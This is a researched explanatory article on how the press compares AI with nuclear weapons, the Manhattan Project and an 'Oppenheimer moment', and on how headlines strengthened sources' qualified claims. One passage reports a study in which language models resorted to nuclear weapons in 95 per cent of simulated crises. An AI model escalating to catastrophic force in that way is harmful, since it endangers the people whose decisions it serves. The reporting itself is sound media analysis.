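# Nuclear weapons and the "Oppenheimer moment" as comparisons in news coverage of AI

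## What is being compared when AI is likened to nuclear weapons?

Since 2023, reporters, columnists, officials and technology executives have often explained artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with nuclear weapons. Some mean the bomb itself. Others mean the Manhattan Project, the secret US government programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, or the treaties and inspections that followed it, or J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb. The term "nuclear comparison" covers all of these.

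Gibbons writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), an essay for the national-security site War on the Rocks, that the nuclear comparison "appears to have won out" over every other way of describing AI. Gibbons supports this with prominent examples rather than a count. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

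A commissioner who wants a crash programme and a researcher who fears human extinction can both say that AI is like the bomb, but they are making different claims and may well want opposite things.

### Four comparisons

News stories tend to run together four claims that stand or fall separately:

- AI is as dangerous as the bomb.
- Companies and governments are building AI the way the United States built the bomb.
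- Governments should control AI the way they control nuclear technology.
- The people making AI stand where Oppenheimer stood.

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the best-known version of the danger claim, a one-sentence statement that the risk of human extinction from AI should be treated as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is quoted in *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. It sets a priority without explaining how AI would kill people or whether the harm would be sudden. CISAC objects to a stronger reading of the comparison, arguing that it is misleadingly simple to equate AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. Some have made much stronger claims than the signatories, including Elon Musk, who called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Klyman and Piliero,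 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*).

The claim about how people build AI concerns who pays, who gives the orders, how much stays secret and what counts as finished. It can be a description or a recommendation. Wright was describing a race that he thought was already under way, while the commission was asking for a programme that did not yet exist. A column in the South China Morning Post rejected the description, arguing that Washington owned the Manhattan Project but is at best a tenant of the AI industry.

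Proposals to control AI usually draw on civilian nuclear regulation rather than on nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero give two examples. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates power plants. Neither agency controls any warheads. Someone who says "control AI like nuclear weapons" and then names one of these agencies is proposing to control AI like reactor fuel, which is milder and perhaps more workable.

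The last claim is about scientists' conscience, and it was still appearing in December 2026. That month, the Common Dreams opinion piece *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argued that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have considerable influence and therefore a "profound moral and political responsibility".

People accept some of these claims and reject others. Klyman and Piliero list catastrophic risk among the similarities between AI and nuclear weapons, but argue that copying nuclear controls will fail. Gibbons thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, yet she finds one of them useful. She compares a US president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, to the head of a frontier company (one that trains the most capable AI models), who can make a similarly solitary decision to release a model that might later contribute to harm on a huge scale. This analogy puts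 the executive in the president's place instead of Oppenheimer's, so it falls outside the list of four, which still covers most of what appears in the news.

A single piece can move quickly from one claim to another. The notes to a podcast episode, Angry Planet's *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*, do this in two short paragraphs. They begin with the idea that AI is as revolutionary and important as nuclear weapons. They then mention "Manhattan Project 2.0" and raise the questions of what AI scientists should learn from the atomic age and whether there could be an AI non-proliferation treaty and an AI version of the IAEA. Even the opening claim differs slightly from saying that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, since "important" is much more flattering than "dangerous".

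Scholars also draw the comparison in several ways, though not the same ways as the press. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and concluded that the analogy is "not monolithic". She sorted the works into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Three of the four are mainly about strategy or rules. None is devoted to the scientist's conscience, partly because Hatz selected works that make recommendations for governance. Some of the historical studies do follow physicists who tried to prevent the bomb, but Oppenheimer is much more prominent in newspapers than in this research.

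### The atomic history behind the comparisons

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split, a process now called fission. Fission releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei, and physicists quickly saw that such a chain reaction might be used to make a bomb.

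The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942, and Oppenheimer became director of its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. On 16 July 1945 the project exploded the first nuclear device in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later.

Several studies in Hatz's review focus on the seven years between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test. Scientists then knew that a bomb was possible in theory, but nobody had one, and a few people tried to slow or prevent its development. The period appeals to writers on AI because many AI researchers also expect systems much more powerful than the ones they have.

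International control came slowly, and only after the bomb had been built. In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan before the United Nations. The plan would have given an international authority control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance and rejected it, then tested its own bomb in August 1949. In 1954, after a security hearing, the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of Oppenheimer, who had argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The IAEA was founded in 1957. In 1968 states began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

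The IAEA was established twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT came twenty-three years after it. Klyman and Piliero stress that states built these controls in response to the destruction of two cities, and they hope governments will regulate AI without first needing a similar catastrophe.

Nuclear arms control has itself weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 2026 conference to review the NPT ended without an agreed document. Anyone who now recommends nuclear arms control as a model for AI therefore needs to specify which period they mean.

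### One headline, taken apart

Journalists rarely argue for a nuclear comparison at length. They usually make it in a brief phrase, as part of a frame, a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some aspects and omits others. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard definition. To frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy.

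Entman's example is the "cold war" frame that long dominated American foreign news. Journalists treated certain civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and US support for the other side as the remedy. A frame does not need all four parts, and one sentence can supply several of them.

What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman's evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the option with a certain outcome was worded as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when it was worded as letting 400 die. The two wordings described identical outcomes, whereas a comparison of AI with the bomb is never equivalent to a plain description of AI. The experiment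 therefore shows that selective wording can influence people, but not how much this particular comparison influences them.

The invented headline "AI faces its Oppenheimer moment" resembles real ones. In July 2026 the technology site TechRadar used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" in the headline of Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (2026), which quotes the director of the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*.

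A reader who takes the invented headline at face value would think the problem is a technology with the destructive power of an atomic bomb. Nobody has written that AI could destroy a city, so nobody has had to produce evidence for it. The word "moment" also implies, without argument, that there is a threshold and that AI has reached it. The atomic bomb had a threshold because the Trinity device would either explode or fail to. Whether AI has a comparable one is disputed.

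The Oppenheimer comparison presents a scientist as the main cause of events and leaves out investors, customers, rival companies and governments. When "AI" is the subject of a sentence about an "Oppenheimer moment", the software seems to be having the crisis of conscience, and readers have to infer that the writer means some unnamed group of people.

The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" implies that the makers of AI bear a heavy responsibility, and also that they rank among the most consequential scientists of the twentieth century. This mixed moral judgment may be why the phrase appeals to both critics and executives. The balance between the two depends on whether the reader remembers Oppenheimer as the director who delivered the bomb in 1945, the adviser who worked on plans for international control in 1946, or the man who lost his clearance in 1954.

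The headline doesn't include a remedy, so readers have to supply one. Someone thinking of 1946 might favour an international authority, while someone thinking of 1954 might want protection for scientists who dissent. Someone thinking of the wartime race could reasonably conclude that it is best to finish first. People in the industry also supply remedies. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was compared with a man "haunted by his creation". He responded to this point about a maker's conscience by calling for an international institution to govern AI, and gave the IAEA, which carries out inspections, as an example.

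Entman notes that a frame can be especially powerful once it becomes a stock term, because anyone who avoids the term risks sounding less credible or not being understood. "Oppenheimer moment" looks like such a term. Entman also cautions that a frame found in a text may not influence its audience, so an analysis of news text like this one can't show how the public reacts. That requires surveys and experiments.

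### AI inside nuclear forces is a different subject

A second kind of story mentions both "AI" and "nuclear" but does not compare them. It covers militaries putting AI into real nuclear weapons systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), these systems include the weapons, the delivery vehicles and platforms, and the command and control infrastructure. Some of the proposed uses are routine, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

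Some diplomacy concerns the use of AI in nuclear command systems. In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution of 1 December 2025, calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Diplomacy has also covered military AI more broadly. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, as Lawder and Chiacu reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

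Readers can easily confuse the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons with AI's role in decisions to use them. The headline of PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project* mentions both the Manhattan Project and AI control of nuclear weapons, and the article discusses which of the many small human decisions behind a launch might pass to a machine. In February 2026 the *New York Post* ran the headline "Bloodthirsty AI models more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) explains that this headline came from a King's College London study in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises.

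That figure describes how models behave when a researcher gives them a fictional arsenal. It is not evidence that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, or that its makers resemble Oppenheimer. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that no political leader would hand a launch decision to a machine. Even if that is right, AI could still be very dangerous for other reasons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* sensibly asks first how good the analogy is and then, as a separate and more important question, what AI will do to nuclear deterrence. As a quick test, a story is using nuclear weapons as a comparison if it would still make sense in a world that had dismantled all of them.

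### The competition

Gibbons mentions electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials as alternatives to the nuclear comparison, along with "at least fifty other things". The number comes from *AI is Like…*, a review by the researcher Matthijs Maas, published by the Institute for Law & AI. The review collects 55 analogies from expert, policy and public debate, including "brain", "alien", "autocomplete on steroids" and "intelligence forklift". Maas groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects.

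Nuclear weapons appear in Maas's list under "critical strategic asset", an analogy that Maas says emphasises geopolitics, races between states and global proliferation to policymakers. Extinction risk has a separate entry. Electricity appears under "generally enabling technology", which emphasises use across many sectors, industrial change and inequality. A minister briefed with the nuclear analogy will probably ask which other countries are close to having AI, while one briefed with the electricity analogy is more likely to ask which regions and workers are going without it.

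Maas does not say which analogy is best. In his view, an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But it can mislead, by missing a key trait of the technology or by attributing to it a trait that it lacks. Critics of the nuclear comparison can therefore test whether it misleads, since who builds AI and how easily it can be copied are questions of fact.

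## How did the comparison enter AI news before the 2023 film?

People who built or funded AI were comparing it with nuclear weapons years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI front-page news. In August 2014 Elon Musk, then best known for running Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that become cleverer than people. Musk tweeted, "We need to be super careful with A.I. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Users shared and favourited the tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*.

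The Independent's headline, *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'*, omits the word "potentially", which appears in the article's opening sentence. As a result, a warning about what AI might become reads as a claim about what it already is.

Sam Altman made the comparison in a private email to Musk on 25 May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He asked whether Y Combinator should "start a Manhattan Project for AI", and expected to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. Altman thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Physicists had reasoned in much the same way about Germany during the Second World War. The text is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and Tech Emails, an online collection of technology executives' correspondence,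 lists it among the documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The email stayed private for years, so it can't have influenced the coverage of 2023. It does show that Altman didn't invent the comparison for journalists, although he was trying to interest Musk, who was very rich, in a project.

Bill Gates made a much calmer comparison on 18 March 2019, at the launch of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. According to the institute, Stanford HAI, he was answering a question about ethics. He said the world had not had many technologies that were "both promising and dangerous". The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* quotes his next sentence: "We had nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, and so far so good." CNET's headline the next day was *Bill Gates says AI should improve education and medicine* (2019), with the nuclear remark in smaller type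 underneath.

### March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. That month The Atlantic published an essay called "AI Is Like … Nuclear Weapons?" It opens with Edward Teller, the Manhattan Project physicist who feared in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The essay then weighs the bomb against other comparisons, such as social media. The two suggest different mistakes, since the public could still argue about the damage from social media after companies had given it to billions of people, but nobody would have survived the disaster Teller feared.

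Teller's story fits AI less well because physicists could calculate the risk he raised. His colleague Hans Bethe worked through the physics and concluded that the air would not catch fire, and later calculations agreed. AI researchers had no comparable equation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in TIME on 29 March, writing of the thresholds a laboratory might cross that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when".

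Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter, published the same day, that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than a thousand people had signed it. He thought the letter asked for far too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, a limit on the computing power anyone could use that would be lowered over time, and tracking of every specialised chip sold. He wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

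Yudkowsky compares the danger of AI with that of nuclear war and ranks AI as the greater. He wanted governments to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs. To convey what fighting a superhuman machine would be like, he instead describes a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program, or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first.

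Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* ran under a picture of the Trinity fireball. The headline is a blunt but defensible summary of Yudkowsky's ranking, but the article misreports him as proposing that the world "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". In a note dated 31 March, he explained that he meant destroying a data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a partial precedent. By then he was also comparing AI with nuclear technology as something a coalition could stop by bombing the place where someone was building it.

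Vice also objected, fairly, that nuclear weapons already exist and people have seen what they do, whereas the machine Yudkowsky feared was hypothetical.

On 31 March, the New York Times published *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be* (Metz, 2023), a profile of Altman. It describes a dinner in the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, at which Altman called the Manhattan Project a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". Oddly, he used OpenAI, a three-year-old start-up, as the yardstick for a project that had employed more than 100,000 people. Altman also worried at the dinner that his company's technology might do serious harm, perhaps even destroy the world, but the comparison was about size and ambition.

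Other news outlets then reported the remark. Business Insider's version of 3 April, *Sam Altman compared the scale of OpenAI with the Manhattan Project* (2023), kept the word "scale" and added a picture of Altman and Oppenheimer pointing at a mushroom cloud. Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023) had a headline about the "dawn of nuclear warfare", which turned Altman's boast about the size of his project into a warning about war.

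### A survey question becomes a headline

On 10 April 2023, Fortune and Fox News both used the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" in headlines about AI. Bove (2023), in Fortune's *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, attributed the prediction to "a third of researchers". Koberg (2023), in Fox News's *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, traced the figure, 36 per cent, to a survey reported in Stanford's annual AI Index.

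The survey was older and narrower than the headlines implied. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) polled specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* reported 480 respondents. The survey asked whether decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The comparison with nuclear war was part of the question, and respondents could only agree or disagree.

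The 36 per cent of respondents had agreed only that such a catastrophe was plausible, but Electronic Specifier, working from a summary by the software company Atlas VPN, told readers that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believed AI *will* cause one. Gizmodo's *AI Could “Cause Global Disaster” on Par with Nuclear War* described the language specialists polled as AI researchers "all over the world". Futurism credited the poll to Stanford, which had only reprinted it. A week earlier, Business Insider had included the 36 per cent figure in its story about Altman. That story mentioned the Manhattan Project and a "nuclear-level catastrophe" within a few paragraphs of each other.

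### Twenty-two words

Some writers made the comparison independently of the industry. Andersen (2023) argued in The Atlantic on 4 May against letting AI control nuclear weapons. He began by observing that no technology since the atomic bomb had "inspired the apocalyptic imagination like artificial intelligence". He was comparing how much the two technologies frighten people, which is easier to defend than claiming that they are equally dangerous.

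Specialists in nuclear risk also made the comparison. The chief executive of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, co-wrote a Newsweek article that May headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". In an interview, Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, cited the article as one of the conflicting views among his staff and contributors.

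The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, then released the extinction statement on 30 May. Its signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement calls for making it a "global priority" to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples of other risks to whole societies that belong beside it.

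The organisers deliberately kept the statement to 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). People who disagreed about what might go wrong, or what to do about it, could all sign something this short. It also left journalists with very little to quote, and nuclear war was one of only two concrete images in it.

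The statement is about priorities and does not claim that extinction from AI is as likely as nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, used looser wording in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline left out pandemics and compared the scale of the two remaining risks instead of listing them as priorities. The press release also quoted Oppenheimer's line "We knew the world would not be the same" and mentioned his later call for international coordination. Hendrycks added that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having "before the creation of the atomic bomb". CNN (2023) reported that on the same day he compared the statement with atomic scientists' warnings about their own inventions.

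So a journalist who opened that one page had the danger of the bomb, Oppenheimer himself and the duty of scientists to speak out, all ready for use. News desks did different things with it:

- Roose wrote that the signatories wanted AI considered a societal risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", which is close to the statement but moves the equality from the priority to the risk.
- *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* went further, telling readers that AI "could create as high a risk of killing off humankind" as nuclear war and pandemics like COVID.
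- For Australia's ABC, Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, stayed nearer the original, with a headline calling the risk a global priority "like pandemics and nuclear war".
- KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* left nuclear war out of the headline altogether.

The looser reading was still in use in February 2024, when Fortune (2024) mentioned in passing that experts saw a risk of extinction "on par with nuclear warfare", leaving out pandemics and the word "priority".

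### Why people in AI knew this history

In 2023 Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's long history of the Manhattan Project, had a following among AI researchers. Rhodes follows a small international group of physicists from early discoveries about the atom to Hiroshima. AI researchers might recognize the physicists' situation. The field is small and its leading people know one another, a theoretical idea becomes a working device faster than most of them expected, and they fear that someone worse will get there first. Altman's 2015 email has similar elements, with its fifty top researchers and its worry about Google.

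Altman seems to have felt the connection personally. At the 2019 dinner he told Metz that "technology happens because it is possible", a paraphrase of Oppenheimer, and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday, 22 April. Business Insider traced the idea to a 1945 speech in which Oppenheimer justified the bomb as a necessary expansion of human knowledge. Hinton also quoted Oppenheimer. Using his words this way can make the work sound inevitable, and people who think a technology is inevitable have less reason to ask whether to build it. Altman evidently did ask, wondering in the same conversation, "Am I doing something good? Or really bad?"

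Sam Altman was still making the comparison in 2025, when he likened the creation of advanced AI to the development of the atomic bomb in a podcast appearance covered by Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project*. He then offered the transistor as a less dramatic example. Others had already applied the comparison to him, as in New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, published in September 2023, after the film.

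Critics had a less sympathetic explanation, which Columbia Journalism Review summarised in June 2023. They said industry leaders exaggerate the threat because it makes them sound both all-powerful and responsible, while they go on selling products that already do harm. The linguist Emily Bender accused the "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to draw attention away from data theft, energy use and bias. These motives could explain why a chief executive would enjoy the comparison in public, but they are a weaker explanation for the private email, or for why academics with nothing to sell signed the statement. Mecklin was more interested in results, and thought the warnings would be useful if they got governments to start writing rules.

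### "Oppenheimer moment" before the film

In the days before Nolan's film opened on 21 July 2023, Quartz reported that the software engineer Alan Cooper was the first to apply the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to AI. Cooper used it as the title of a keynote speech in February 2018 and defined it as "that moment when you realize that your best intentions were subverted", when people use a product in ways its makers neither expected nor wanted. His example was a programmer who isn't racist but whose algorithms might be. This is far from the threat of human extinction, and it also differs from Oppenheimer's case, since the US government used the bomb for the purpose it had funded.

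Quartz also reported that the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the phrase in June 2023, but the evidence for this is weaker. The article quotes him on the damage that AI systems passing as people could do to society, but does not quote him using the words "Oppenheimer moment". Quartz says that several technology experts took up the phrase after Nolan began promoting the film in 2022, so these uses, including any by Harari, came before the premiere but not necessarily before the film's influence. Cooper's speech clearly came before that influence. The phrase was therefore in use before Nolan, who said that AI researchers had used it when speaking to him, but its earlier meaning was much milder.

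### Did reporters borrow the comparison or choose it?

One well-supported explanation for the coverage of spring 2023 is that reporters repeated what their sources told them. Musk, Gates and Altman had all made the comparison, the survey team wrote it into a question, and the Center for AI Safety put it in a press release. That July, Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023) told radio listeners that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had explicitly framed the risks in this way.

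But repetition alone would not explain why the published versions in these examples are often more strongly worded than the originals. This is usually because somebody removed a qualification, such as Musk's "potentially" or the survey's "plausible". Sources had also offered milder material alongside the stronger claims, but it tended not to reach the headline.

Bill Gates mentioned nuclear weapons when he spoke about AI at Stanford in 2019, but the resulting headline was about education and medicine. On 13 July 2023, eight days before the film opened, Fortune published *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023), whose headline also quoted him as saying "It's not as grim as some people think". Gates was fairly optimistic both times, but only the 2023 headline led with nuclear weapons. Other differences may have contributed, since the Stanford event was partly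 about health and education, and by July 2023 Gates had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Still, his willingness to make the comparison can't account for the change, because he had been making it since 2019.

The other explanation is that journalists needed a familiar image for a new danger. After ChatGPT, they were writing about possible extinction but had nothing to photograph, and Roose noted that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how the disaster would happen. A mushroom cloud gave readers an immediate picture of disaster. This explanation fits the pictures that Vice and Business Insider chose and Andersen's opening line, which needed no source in the industry. It fits The Atlantic's essay on rival comparisons less well, since a writer who only needed an image would have had no reason to weigh it against others.

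The two explanations are most convincing together. People in AI supplied the comparison, and editors looking for something readers could picture used it more often and more strongly than their sources had. KSL's headline on the extinction statement shows that editors had a choice.

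## What did the film Oppenheimer add, and what did its director say?

Christopher Nolan's three-hour film *Oppenheimer* follows the physicist from his student years, through the Manhattan Project, to the hearing that cost him his security clearance. It has no artificial intelligence in it. It opened on 21 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, and reached an unusually large audience for a film of scientists and politicians talking in offices. It took almost a billion dollars worldwide that year, according to SlashFilm's *Christopher Nolan Says AI Could Not Have Predicted Oppenheimer's Success*, on a budget that BFI's *Christopher Nolan* puts at about $100 million. In March 2024 it won seven Academy Awards, including best picture.

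The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons already had the image of the mushroom cloud, and the film added a person and a story. Nolan wrote the script in the first person, as if he were Oppenheimer, and shot the close-ups with the high-resolution IMAX cameras that directors normally save for landscapes and explosions. In an interview with NPR's Fresh Air, which appeared online as Michigan Public's *'Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world'* (2023), he said the story pivots between the success of the Trinity test and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The audience follows a man who badly wants a device to work, sees it work, and is then horrified. Readers need to know roughly that plot to understand the phrase "Oppenheimer moment."

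### A film about nuclear weapons

Nolan talked about the film differently before reporters began asking him about AI. In mid-May 2023 he spoke to Mecklin, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in an interview published on 17 July (Mecklin, 2023). Neither man mentions AI. Nolan recalls growing up in England in the early 1980s, when nuclear war was "the biggest fear we all had". While he was writing the script, one of his teenage sons told him that nobody really worried about nuclear weapons anymore. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made the subject topical again. By the end of his research, Nolan was most frightened that people were starting to discuss small battlefield nuclear weapons as an acceptable option.

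He also said he was drawn to the story by the physicists' fear that the Trinity test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said they could not completely rule this out and "went ahead anyway", which is more dramatic than the history, given Hans Bethe's calculations. In the film's last scene, Oppenheimer reminds Albert Einstein of the old fear of a chain reaction that would destroy the world, and says he believes they did start one. He means the arms race, so the film uses the feared accident as an image of a race between states. People who worry about AI tend to worry about both an accident and a race.

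Nolan told Mecklin, "I don't make films to send a message," although he added that part of his intention was to reiterate the "unique and extraordinary danger of nuclear weapons". This fits poorly with the headline of the news agency AFP's interview with him two months later, *'Oppenheimer' a warning to world on AI, says director Nolan*. In that story, Becker (2023) reported that Nolan insisted the film was a warning to a world grappling with artificial intelligence. The story, which also ran in Inquirer Entertainment as *'Oppenheimer' a warning to world on AI, says director Christopher Nolan*, quotes Matt Damon, who plays the general in charge of the Manhattan Project. Damon spoke about the danger of nuclear disaster, which he said he had somehow put out of his mind until the invasion of Ukraine.

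Mecklin never asked Nolan about AI, so we can't conclude from the interview that Nolan wasn't thinking about it. By July, Nolan was calling Oppenheimer's story a "cautionary tale" for people developing new technology. It's fair to say that he hoped AI researchers would use the film as a warning, though that poorly describes why he made it.

### The strikes

The Hollywood strikes gave reporters a reason to bring up AI. Film and television writers had been on strike since May and wanted a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts. The actors' union, which also had grievances about AI, called its own strike on 13 July, eight days before the film opened. Writers and actors had not been on strike together since 1960. The studio cancelled the film's New York premiere because of the actors' strike.

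WIRED had already asked Nolan about AI in June, and other outlets drew opposite headlines from the interview. *Christopher Nolan "Optimistic" About the Future of AI in Filmmaking* (Okazawa, 2023) presented him as a director who had not joined the opponents of AI. *Christopher Nolan Reveals His Thoughts On The Dangers Of AI* (Thiessen) led with his worry that people would use AI to abandon their responsibilities. Both are defensible, because Nolan liked AI as a tool for visual effects but objected to people using it as an excuse. He also criticized the press, saying that few journalists had bothered to write about AI until a chatbot could write an article for a local newspaper, and then "suddenly it's a crisis".

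### "Their Oppenheimer moment"

The most widely repeated remark came from a preview screening at the Whitby Hotel in New York. Photo captions date the event to Saturday 15 July, the day before the anniversary of the Trinity test. Chuck Todd, who presented NBC's political programme Meet the Press, moderated a discussion among Nolan, the physicists Carlo Rovelli and Kip Thorne, Los Alamos laboratory director Thom Mason, and Kai Bird, co-author of the biography Nolan adapted.

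When Todd asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer, Nolan said he hoped so. He said that when he talked to leading AI researchers, "they literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment". He said they were looking to history to ask what responsibilities scientists have when they develop technologies "that may have unintended consequences".

Nolan was reporting what AI researchers had told him about their own responsibilities, but headlines often left the researchers out. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* presented the phrase as his own warning and applied it to the technology instead of the researchers. Weiss, in *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"*, kept the researchers but presented the comparison as Nolan's own. In Fox News's *'Oppenheimer' director Christopher Nolan says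 AI in film carries 'responsibilities'*, Thayer explained his remark as a comment on AI entering the entertainment industry, but the words she quotes are about AI researchers looking back at Oppenheimer and asking "what could have been done differently?"

"Unintended consequences" is an odd phrase to use about the atomic bomb. It fits the arms race better, and Alan Cooper's 2018 speech better still. Nolan's version of the Oppenheimer moment was closer to Cooper's than to the extinction statement. Readers who saw "Oppenheimer moment" in a headline next to "warns" would probably not have guessed that.

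Two outlets also misreported what Nolan called "terrifying". He had been complaining about companies that talk about algorithms without understanding them, and about people in his own business who "don't want to take responsibility for whatever that algorithm does". He then said, "Applied to AI, that's a terrifying possibility." He meant people refusing responsibility for what AI does, but Rolling Stone UK reported that he had warned of the "terrifying possibility" of artificial intelligence itself. Euronews (2023) reported that he meant AI's "terrifying" influence in Hollywood, although in the quotation later in the article he goes straight on to talk about weapons.

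Nolan made some of this confusion easy by predicting, in the same answer, that AI systems would end up "in charge of nuclear weapons", which is a separate matter from whether AI resembles the bomb. He then said "we're doomed", but in the version Weiss reports, this was conditional on our letting people claim that an AI system is separate from the person who programs it or uses it.

### Which researchers said it?

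Nolan repeated the claim for a month. He cited "the leading researchers in the field of AI" in New York, "a lot of the AI researchers I talk to" when speaking to Fox News, and "a lot of the researchers in AI" on Fresh Air on 14 August. Quartz described the people he had spoken to as petrified that AI might get out of hand. None of these reports names a researcher, and the New York panel included nobody who worked in AI and could have backed him up.

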